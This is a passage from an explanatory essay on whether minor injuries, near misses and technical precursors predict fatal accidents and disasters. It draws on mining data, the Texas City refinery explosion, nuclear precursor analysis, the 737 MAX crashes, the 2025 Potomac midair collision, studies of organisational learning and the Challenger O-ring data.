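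But as Wright argued, an unstable ratio doesn't show that minor and major accidents have different causes. Comparing causes is also hard because the result depends on how finely researchers divide them. An analysis of 91,773 injuries in Pennsylvania in 1953 found unsafe acts in 93% of non-fatal cases and 97% of fatal ones, and hazardous conditions in 92% and 94%. The causes look almost identical because the categories are so broad that nearly every accident fits both.

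### Do deaths fall when injuries fall?

Manuele argues that minor injuries and deaths don't fall together, though they should if they share most of their causes. The frequency of American workers' compensation claims fell by 54.7% between 1991 and 2008, but the cheapest claims fell most. Between 1999 and 2003, the percentage fall in claims above $50,000 was about a fifth of the fall in claims below $2,000. This is indirect evidence, since a claim's cost is a rough measure of severity and rising medical costs can push similar injuries into a higher band. Rebbitt reports that deaths themselves have also fallen much more slowly than injuries since the 1990s.

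Some of this gap may be due to underreporting. Cooper's *Safety Metrics* cites British estimates which suggest that workers fail to report 57% to 80% of incidents, and that employers fail to pass on about half of those they should report to the regulator. Deaths are much harder to hide, so if companies put more pressure on workers not to report injuries, recorded injuries would fall while deaths stayed the same, even if the actual number of injuries had not changed.

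American states with few recorded injuries among construction workers tend to have more deaths among them, according to RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012). These states are mostly in the South, with lower wages, weaker unions and less generous compensation. Workers there have less to gain from reporting an injury and may have more to fear, so underreporting could also explain the low injury rates.

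Even if accurate figures showed that minor injuries had fallen by half and deaths by a fifth, they would refute only the strong version of the triangle, in which deaths fall in proportion to minor injuries. Minor injuries and deaths could still share some causes.

In the United States, a work injury is recordable if it needs more than first aid. The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of recordable cases per 200,000 hours of work, or about 100 full-time workers for a year. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) found no association between this rate and deaths in 15 years of monthly figures from ten construction companies. They concluded that recordable injuries and deaths happen for different reasons.

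Their other results make that conclusion doubtful. They estimate that 96% to 98% of the variation in the injury rate is random. If a company has one recordable injury in 200,000 hours, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66, a thirtyfold difference. Such a noisy measure would probably fail to predict deaths even if injuries and deaths had the same causes. The study is a good reason not to choose a contractor by last year's injury rate, but it is weak evidence about whether injuries and deaths share causes.

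### What happened at 27,446 mines

A much larger sample can average out this noise. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) covers 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012, using reports that mines must file by law. It tests whether the accidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next.

For each kind of event, they fitted a model of the form

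log odds of a death in year t = B₀ + B₁ × (number of events in year t − 1)

The odds ratio, calculated from B₁, is the factor by which each additional event multiplies the odds of a death the following year. Large mines have more accidents of every kind because more people work there, so another model included hours worked and all four kinds of event together.

| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio, each kind alone | Odds ratio, with hours and other events |
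|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other injury needing medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent link between less serious incidents and deaths came from the size of the mine. Doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a death by about 70%. After adjusting for hours worked, a disabling injury still raised the odds by 37% and an event without injury by 2%, but ordinary injuries made almost no difference.

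More severe injuries generally predicted deaths better, but there was an exception. Disabling injuries were the strongest predictor, yet injuries that led to no lost workdays predicted deaths slightly better than those that did. Yorio and Moore suspected that the official categories were too crude, so they also grouped mines by the total number of workdays lost or restricted. Compared with mines that had none, and adjusting for hours worked, the odds of a death were no higher at mines with up to 16 such days. They were 1.75 times as high at mines with 17 to 100 days and 2.69 times as high at mines with more than 100.

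The paper estimates that about 83 near misses would equal the effect of one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply. The odds ratio is 1.08 for a near miss and 6.63 for a disabling injury, and 1.08 to the 25th power is more than 6.63, so the model implies about 25 near misses. When the model includes hours and other events, it implies about 16. Neither 25 nor 16 comes close to being a universal ratio.

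These results partly support the triangle. A mine's earlier injuries helped predict deaths, and more severe injuries predicted them better. According to Cooper, a 2020 follow-up study of mines also found that past injuries help predict deaths. But the warning is weak for any single mine. Deaths occurred in 668 mine-years, or roughly one in 300. A disabling injury at a mine with that average risk would raise the risk to about one in 220, which might help an inspector decide where to go first but wouldn't justify closing the mine.

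The earlier events also seem to show which mines are dangerous rather than when a death is near. When Yorio and Moore tried intervals shorter than a year, such as a month, the effect disappeared, which they attribute to the large number of months with no accidents. They also didn't control for the type of mine. Nearly half the mines in the sample were sand and gravel operations, and roof falls may predict deaths partly because they happen in underground mines, which inspectors already know are more dangerous.

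Yorio and Moore conclude that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths by some unknown amount, although they did not compare the causes of injuries and deaths. Their conclusion is plausible if careless management causes both, but a mine that prevents minor incidents would look the same in their data as one that merely stops reporting them.

### Counting the events that could have killed

About three quarters of the mines' events without injury were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or the working face, any of which could have killed a miner standing underneath. These events were not typical near misses, so their link with later deaths supports a narrower idea than Heinrich's, that small events help predict deaths when they could easily have been fatal themselves.

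Many safety specialists now recommend counting only events that have what they call serious injury or fatality potential. A steel beam that falls from a crane and misses everyone would count, but a clerk's twisted ankle on a level floor would not, even if the clerk were off work for six weeks. The approach resembles the precursor analysis that nuclear regulators use, but it usually relies on judgement instead of a calculated probability. Manuele criticises Heinrich but accepts that frequent accidents may be a warning when they involve a large source of energy, such as moving vehicles or electricity.

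Taubitz, General Motors' global safety director in the late 1980s, recalls in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. He found it hard to persuade senior managers of this, because they believed that deaths would disappear if minor injuries fell almost to zero.

*Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, June 2026) is the newest test of the idea. Trained observers visited worksites run by utilities and construction companies and looked for hazards with more than 1,500 joules of energy, about the energy of a 76-kilogram person falling two metres. They recorded the share that had a direct control, which is a safeguard that works even if a worker makes a mistake, such as a guardrail but not a warning sign. On average, only about half of the hazards had one.

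Companies with a larger share of their hazards under control had fewer serious injuries and deaths over the next four months. Each additional percentage point was associated with about 3% fewer of these cases. On the fitted curve, a company with 1,000 workers would have about 2.5 cases a year with none of its hazards controlled and 0.5 with half of them controlled.

This is encouraging but preliminary. The companies reported 106 serious or fatal cases, including four deaths, over 22 months. If the cases were spread evenly, only about 19 fell in the four months that the model was meant to predict. Hallowell helped to devise the measure, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Companies that held better safety briefings before each job had more serious injuries afterwards. Bayona and colleagues suggest this may be because those companies report more openly. If reporting can explain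 that result, it could also have distorted the others.

But they also found that companies with fewer recordable injuries in the previous 18 months had better control of dangerous hazards. Control was nearly four percentage points better for each recordable injury fewer per 200,000 hours worked. Injury rates therefore seem to contain some information about lethal hazards, even if observing the hazards directly is better.

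### Texas City and process safety

Counting potentially fatal events at worksites still leaves out much of what can go wrong in a refinery or chemical plant. Engineers distinguish personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls, cuts and vehicle collisions, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials and energy contained. A failure of personal safety usually hurts one or two people, while a failure of process safety can cause an explosion that kills dozens, including people who weren't involved in the work that went wrong.

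On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that helped raise the octane of petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower about 52 metres tall until it was nearly full, while a faulty gauge showed a depth of less than three metres. Liquid overflowed through a vent stack that opened directly into the air, and the vapour exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

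The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that the refinery's recordable injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. Yet accidents there killed three workers in 2004. Three deaths hardly affect the injury rate at a site with thousands of workers, because each death counts the same as a cut that needs stitches.

The injury rate did not measure the risk of an explosion. Years of budget cuts had left equipment in poor condition, but a worn-out gauge does not raise the injury rate until it contributes to an accident. The vent system had released flammable vapour in at least eight earlier incidents since 1994. In most of the 19 start-ups during the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of the gauge. Events like these could lead to an explosion, but the injury rate did not include them because nobody was hurt. Some people at the refinery did see the danger,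 and its safety plan for 2005 included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at its American refineries. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the recordable injury rate was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004.

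Texas City shows that a plant can greatly reduce falls without controlling leaks. But it is a single case, chosen because it ended in disaster, so it can't show that refineries with low injury rates are more likely to explode. Good managers may well prevent both falls and leaks, in which case the two rates would tend to decline together.

The Chemical Safety Board recommended that the industry develop separate measures of process safety, and the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for them in 2010. The standard also arranges events in a triangle, but with large escapes of hazardous material at the top, smaller escapes in the middle, and events that challenge a safety system, such as the opening of a relief valve, below them.

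## How well do near misses and precursors predict technical disasters?

A relief valve opening at a refinery is better evidence about the risk of an explosion than a worker cutting a hand, because it can be one of the events that lead to an explosion. Most such events don't end in disaster, so a safety manager needs to know how likely each one was to do so. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been estimating this probability for reactor faults since 1979, through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

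### Putting a number on a fault

Reactor operators must report certain faults and shutdowns to the NRC. Staff drop the ones that clearly posed little risk and place each of the rest in a fault model of the plant, a probabilistic risk assessment like those that engineers use to predict core melts. They mark the broken equipment as failed and recalculate. (For many faults they reuse a similar calculation from an NRC inspection.)

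NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* distinguishes two kinds of event. In the first, something happens that could lead to an accident, such as the plant losing its outside electricity, and staff calculate the chance that it would have damaged the core. In the second, a part was broken for a while but nothing happened that required it, and staff calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

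Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity and has two barriers left. One is a diesel generator, which fails one time in 50. The other is a steam-driven pump that can cool the core without electricity, and it fails one time in 200. If core damage requires both to fail, its probability is

1/50 × 1/200 = 1/10,000

Now suppose the outside supply stays on, but the generator is broken for three months. If the plant loses outside power about once every 25 years, the chance of losing it in those three months is about 1%. The pump would then be the only barrier, so the chance of core damage is 0.01 × 1/200, or 50 in a million. With a working generator it would have been one in a million, so the fault added 49 in a million.

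Analysts can add up these probabilities over many years and divide the total by the number of reactor-years to estimate the rate of core-damage accidents. Ten events like the first example would add up to 0.001 expected accidents. Wheatley and colleagues used this method to estimate the rate at US plants since 1980, a period in which none had a core-damage accident.

Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the barriers fail independently. If one in ten generator failures were caused by flooding that also disabled the pump, the probability in the first example would be about one in 480, or 21 times higher. The tsunami at Fukushima caused this kind of joint failure when it flooded most of the plant's backup generators.

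### What the NRC's counts show

The NRC calls a fault a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to the chance of core damage, an important precursor at one in 10,000, and a significant precursor at one in 1,000. For accidents that have begun, the lowest threshold can be higher and varies between plants. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana carried a six in a million chance of core damage, but it didn't count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant that July did count, with a four in a million chance of core damage.

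Operators submitted 165 event reports in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, nine of which were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection and involved a fault that had not led to an event report.

The programme recorded 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. Two were important precursors, both losses of outside power, and they accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Each therefore carried about 67 times as much risk as the average of the other 72. Halving the number of those 72 would have reduced the total risk by less than a fifth, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of danger.

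Hunter found no significant trend in total risk over the decade and takes the flat or falling rates of precursors as a sign that safety management is working. But when two events make up most of the total, one more or one fewer such event would change it greatly, so a real change in risk would be hard to detect.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The most famous nuclear precursor happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a six-month-old plant in Ohio. A false signal cut off the water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, and pressure rose. NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* records that a relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, and that a relay was missing from its control circuit. Pressure in the reactor fell by more than 60% in about 21 minutes.

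The reactor was losing water, but one gauge showed the water level rising. The operators apparently trusted it and interfered with the emergency cooling. After 20 to 25 minutes, one of them realised that the relief valve was open and stopped the leak by closing a second valve. The plant had been running at only 9% of full power, and there were no serious consequences.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The same kind of gauge misled the operators, who cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to fewer than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and much of the core was left without water and badly damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have survived if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone.

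The Davis-Besse event is strong evidence that small failures give warning of large ones, because the Three Mile Island accident followed nearly the same path and some people recognised the danger in advance. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, core damage would have been quite possible, "perhaps" probable. His estimate was an informal version of the calculation that the NRC now makes. Neither the company nor the NRC passed the lesson on to other plants in time.

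Precursors look less predictive when we count how many of them led to disaster. Relief valves of this kind had reportedly stuck open nine times before 1979 without destroying a core. If that count is right, about one stuck valve in ten ended in disaster. That rate is alarming for a reactor, but an engineer who predicted a meltdown each time a valve stuck would usually have been wrong.

Davis-Besse had another narrow escape on 9 June 1985. An operator's error and several equipment failures disabled both backup pumps, and the steam generators boiled dry in about 15 minutes. UCS (2005), a note by the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites the NRC's estimate that the core could have been uncovered in 37 minutes if the operators hadn't restored cooling. Neither Davis-Besse nor any similar American plant later had a meltdown. One reason may be that people repaired what had gone wrong, in which case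 it would be a mistake to count the 1985 event as a false alarm.

Analysts could also have expected an accident like Three Mile Island without knowing about Davis-Besse. According to the President's Commission, a 1974 study of reactor safety implied that one was likely within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run. The estimate did not indicate where or when the accident would happen. The Davis-Besse event showed a specific way it could happen, and therefore what engineers needed to fix.

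### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS, flight-control software new to the MAX, to push the nose down repeatedly. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, and 157 people died. The first crash was an excellent warning of the second, but it was already a disaster, so small failures had to come before it to be useful as warnings.

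The only near miss came a day earlier, on 28 October, when the same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on a flight from Bali to Jakarta. Another pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. They didn't mention this step in the maintenance log, so the mechanics couldn't tell how serious the fault was.

A longer record would have been misleading. Sensors of this type had failed on older 737s without causing crashes, because those aircraft had no MCAS. A base rate calculated from those failures would have made the fault look nearly harmless. With MCAS, a failed sensor could lead to a crash much more easily, because the system relied on one sensor at a time and only the pilots could stop it.

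After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told crews how to respond to the fault. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. According to Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional committee that investigated, the FAA was assuming that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly, but the next crew to face the fault crashed.

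In the three known cases, crews saved one aircraft and lost two. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but this result would be very unlikely if crews could save the aircraft 99% of the time, as assumed. The FAA had identified the right precursor but greatly overestimated the crews' ability to prevent a crash.

### The 2025 collision at Washington

Aviation near misses are more informative where traffic is heavy and radar records all of it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

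The helicopter was flying a published route that passed close to the approach to runway 33. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), counts encounters between helicopters and commercial airliners near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial flight operations.

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
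| Under 1 nautical mile (6,076 feet) | Under 400 feet | 15,214 |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 |

A forecaster could not simply scale these numbers down to get the chance of a collision. If aircraft had crossed paths at random, lowering the horizontal cutoff from a nautical mile to 600 feet would have cut the number of encounters about tenfold, but it cut them 72-fold. Pilots and controllers, or the layout of the routes, may have kept aircraft apart. In either case, most of the 15,214 encounters were ordinary traffic, and many pilots would have had the other aircraft in sight.

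One standard indicator even suggested that Washington was safer than average. Airliners carry a system that orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Between February 2020 and February 2025, it issued 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the system doesn't issue them below 900 feet, where it would give too many false alarms. The collision happened at about 278 feet, so the indicator could not detect the events most relevant to the collision.

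Other data related more directly to how the accident happened. In the 13 months before the collision, 523 helicopter flights used the stretch of the route where it happened, and half of them flew above the permitted altitude at some point. About 7% of landings from the south used runway 33. Pilots approaching that runway had reported swerving to avoid helicopters, and a military helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the same area in 2013.

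The FAA could have combined these facts, as the NRC does for a reactor, by estimating how often an airliner approached runway 33 while a helicopter passed beneath, how often the helicopter was too high, and how often both the controller and the pilots would fail to notice. The result would have been rough, but it would have shown that the remaining protection depended mainly on people seeing each other, at night as well as by day. The NTSB concluded that the data showed a risk of collision before the accident and that the FAA failed to recognise it.

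### Hindsight and false alarms

All three cases are known because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often similar warnings lead to nothing. At Washington, investigators knew which reports to look for after the collision, but before it those reports were scattered among many others. Airline pilots filed 16,116 voluntary safety reports connected with the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, and 85 of them, or one in 190, concerned close calls with helicopters. Among the reports that controllers had to file between 2013 and 2024, the share was one in 1,900.

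Hindsight can also make unrelated events look like warnings. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, at least two American pilots reported that the nose of a MAX had dropped when they switched on the autopilot. After the second crash, newspapers presented these reports as missed warnings. But MCAS works only when the autopilot is off, so the pilots had probably experienced a different problem.

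Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause or outcome once some evidence is known, shows how large the false-alarm problem can be. Suppose that one industrial site in 1,000 has a disaster in a given year. A certain pattern of faults appears beforehand at 90% of the sites that have one, and at 5% of the sites that don't. The chance of a disaster at a site with the pattern is then

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

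or about one in 57. In a group of 10,000 sites, the pattern would appear at about 509 of them, and nine of those would have a disaster. An investigator who studied only the ten disasters would find the pattern before nine of them and might think it an almost perfect predictor. Someone who had to act beforehand would be wrong 98% of the time.

The warning is still useful, since it raises the risk about eighteenfold. Whether to act on it depends on the cost of the response. If a disaster costs $1 billion and a $100,000 inspection prevents a third of them, inspecting every site with the pattern would bring expected savings of about $6 million per site. Closing all those sites for a year might not be worth the cost. The FAA needed less evidence to move a helicopter route than it would have needed to ground a fleet of aircraft, because moving a route is a much smaller step.

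A second warning can narrow the search if it is independent of the first. If a site shows two independent patterns, each as accurate as the one above, the chance of a disaster rises to about 24%. A second report of the same event, or a second indicator that depends on the same badly kept records, would add much less. For rarer disasters, even good evidence leaves a low probability. If only one site in 100,000 had a disaster each year, a single warning would raise the chance to about one in 5,600.

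### When precursors are informative

The Bayes calculation depends on how often the warning appears without a disaster, which analysts can estimate well only under certain conditions. It helps most to know how an accident would happen, because analysts can then pick out the relevant events from thousands of others. The NRC can ignore a broken office heater and worry about a missing relay, whereas before October 2018 airlines didn't know that MCAS existed.

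Near misses also give more warning when several independent barriers stand between a fault and a disaster. If the last barrier fails one time in 100, an average of 99 near misses come before the first accident, but if it fails two times in three, the average is only 0.5. The 737 MAX seems to have been close to the second case, so a long series of near misses before the first crash was unlikely.

The system also has to run often enough for precursors to appear, and a design change can make the earlier record irrelevant, as it did for the 737.

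Finally, the record has to be reasonably complete. American aviation has several systems for learning about incidents that people might otherwise not report. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA and NASA set up in 1976, takes voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA runs it so that reporters don't have to identify themselves to the FAA, which regulates them. The law also bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone. Analysts look for urgent hazards, merge reports of the same event, remove names and add the results to a public database.

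Even this system records only a small share of events. A search for close calls between airliners and helicopters near Reagan National found 33 reports from 1988 to 2024, or about one a year. Radar data since 2018 showed helicopters on the two main routes coming within 500 feet of airliners five to six times a month. Some of those pilots could see each other and had nothing to report, but others may not have known how close they were.

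Military aircraft made 79% of the helicopter flights on routes near the airport in the 13 months before the accident, but the army's own reporting system contained no near misses there from October 2019 to February 2025. A former FAA safety specialist told the NTSB that managers at the control tower discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". An FAA program that scanned radar data flagged 874 risky encounters in three years, but the staff who reviewed them classed none as a near collision.

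A change in the number of reports is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose an airline has 1,000 near misses in one year and its pilots report 10% of them. The next year it has 800 and they report 20%. Reports rise from 100 to 160 while near misses fall by a fifth. Recorded near misses can also fall when actual ones do not. The FAA stopped adding to its public database of near collisions in 2021 because of a software change, and a reader who took the missing entries as a sign of safety would have badly underestimated the danger in Washington.

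Automatic measurements such as radar avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on a pilot's willingness to report. But they can be compared only if everyone counts the same thing, and the FAA had no standard definition of a dangerously close encounter, so nobody could say how many other airports had a pattern like Washington's but no collision. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition and publish every encounter that meets it. This would provide the denominator needed to test such warnings before an accident.

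## Do organisations learn from small failures, or get used to them?

Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Reagan National Airport for decades before the 2025 collision, but the helicopter route stayed where it was. The close calls gave warning of the collision, but those in charge of the route did not learn from them. People who survive a small failure can take it as a sign of danger and fix the cause, or take it as proof that the system copes and worry less about the next one. Organisations do both, but the evidence that they learn is weaker than it first appears, especially for small failures.

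### Do failure rates fall after failures?

Researchers usually test for learning by checking whether organisations that have had failures go on to have fewer. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) did this for 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. An airline's rate was lower by 0.041 events per 100,000 departures for each event it had had in the previous three years, with older events counting less. That is only about 1% of the average rate of 4.07.

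The variety of causes mattered more. Airlines whose events each had a wider mix of causes (by one standard deviation) had 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, a difference of about a fifth of the average rate. An airline executive gave an example of how variety can help. One of the company's pilots took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a mechanic forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil. The two accidents seemed unrelated, so the airline looked deeper and found that both men had been hurrying to keep flights on time. Airlines that repeatedly had events with the same cause did not go on to have fewer of them, except where an accident had only one cause.

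The study leaves open whether small failures help to prevent large ones. Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether incidents were followed by fewer incidents, and accidents by fewer accidents, but not whether incidents were followed by fewer accidents. Their model fitted best when an event lost a third of its original weight each year, reaching zero after three years, which suggests that the lessons faded.

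Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, compared fatal and minor accidents at American coal mines between 1983 and 2006. According to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*, a fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years, but the benefit was gone after about five years. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by 7%, for only a year. Madsen suggests that people forget partly because 37% of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of a mine's workers would remain five years after an accident.

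The 85% figure probably rests on very few repeat accidents. The sample had 938 fatal accidents, and an average mine had one every 250 years. If the mines that had accidents were average, only seven or eight of the accidents would be followed by another at the same mine within two years, even without any learning.

The 7% figure also seems to conflict with Yorio and Moore's finding that mines with more disabling injuries had more deaths the following year. Both could be true if dangerous mines have more accidents of every kind, but each mine becomes a little more careful after an accident.

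The lessons of failure seem to last longer in spaceflight. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) covers more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Companies and government agencies that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that these organisations kept 89% of what they learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they learned from successes. At those rates, they would lose half the knowledge from a failure in about six years, and half the knowledge from a success in about eight months. But they learned little from near misses and small failures.

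Organisations can also learn from each other. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of large American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. Railways benefited more from their own experience when their accident rate was close to their target, and more from other railways’ experience when it was well above or below.

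Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours*, found that freight railways in the same period learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own. Much of this learning came through outside investigators' recommendations and regulators' actions. Investigators usually concentrate on serious accidents, so companies may learn much less from each other's small ones, unless a regulator notices a pattern among them.

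Lessons from past failures do not always reach newcomers to a field. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed on its first three launches. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* points out that some of the causes resembled those of failures in rockets that first flew decades earlier.

### How random data can look like learning

Some of these results may be partly a statistical illusion. Researchers often test whether an organisation's chance of failure depends on its running totals of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that this method produces apparent evidence of learning even in random data.

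Suppose a surgical team always has a 1% chance of failure. Its record consists of runs of successes, each ending in a failure, so within any run the failure comes when the total of successes is highest. The analysis therefore makes successes appear to raise the risk of failure, and failures, each of which starts a new run, appear to lower it. In a test of the method on 1,000 random records of 1,000 trials each, most records showed statistically significant learning, although there was none.

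The paper lists the airline, railway and launch studies among those that use similar models, but adds that this does not refute them, because their other adjustments may reduce the problem. The airline study may be less affected, since it counts events in a three-year window rather than a running total. The coal-mine study is not on the list, and the illusion would not obviously explain why the benefit disappeared after five years.

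For American liver transplants, the result depends on the method. When a test used running totals, hospitals seemed to learn from patients who died within a day of surgery, but the same method produced an effect about twice as large from random data. A better test used 111,619 transplants and looked only at the outcomes of recent operations. If the previous patient at a hospital had died within a day, the next patient's risk was about 1.9%, compared with an average of 1.2%. Deaths further back made no clear difference.

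This is evidence against quick learning, but it doesn't rule out slower improvements in training or procedure. Many of the patients may also have died for reasons the surgeons couldn't have learned from.

### When a near miss looks like a success

Experiments suggest why people might learn little from small failures. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge a fictional NASA manager who had skipped a review of a spacecraft and missed a design flaw. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem, and the craft survived only because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the craft was lost. People rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and much lower after the loss, although he made the same decisions each time.

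In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive when a severe storm was likely. They knew that driving through a storm carried a 40% risk of wrecking the wheels. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Surviving earlier storms would have given the people who drove on some reason to think the risk was lower, but probably not enough to justify such a large change in behaviour. At a 40% risk per storm, the rover would have only a 22% chance of surviving three storms, so surviving all three would be modest evidence that the real risk was below 40%.

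The way a near miss is described can affect whether people become more or less cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin tested this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), using scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. People took more risks after reading about a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. They took more precautions when the account made clear that a disaster had almost happened, for example by mentioning that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car.

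These were hypothetical choices, but airlines seem to behave similarly. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. A flaw in the study's model that made airlines appear to learn when they hadn't would probably affect both kinds of near miss, so the difference between them is more informative than either result alone.

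Fear of blame may also keep people from learning, because someone who expects punishment has a reason to argue that they did nothing wrong. Haunschild and Sullivan cite research by Michael Morris and Paul Moore, who found that private pilots learned more from their mishaps than commercial pilots did. Morris and Moore attributed this to commercial pilots having to answer to supervisors.

### Challenger

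Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle off the ground. Each was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint kept hot gas from escaping. The gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but it eroded one on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981.

NASA kept flying the shuttle, and on a later flight gas eroded a sealing ring to a third of its radius. In tests, a ring had not failed until a cut was three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that the design did not allow for any erosion. The erosion showed that engineers did not understand the joint, so they could not assume that the damage would be no worse next time.

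In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his managers in a memo that the failure of a booster joint could cost lives. On the evening of 27 January 1986, freezing weather was forecast for *Challenger*'s launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings in the joints on that flight, but it had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so NASA's managers said the evidence was inconclusive. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

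The joints were at about 31°F when *Challenger* took off. One of them leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers and managers had concentrated on the flights with damage. The pattern is much clearer with the undamaged flights included. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
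|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the probability p of damage to each of the six main O-rings at temperature T, in degrees Fahrenheit:

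ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

Each ring had an estimated 82% chance of damage at 31°F and 14% at 60°F. Combining these figures with an estimate of how likely damage was to end in disaster gives a risk of losing the shuttle through a failed joint of at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

The 13% is uncertain because they knew how the flight had ended and because their estimate extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch. But NASA could have decided to wait for a warmer day without a precise figure.

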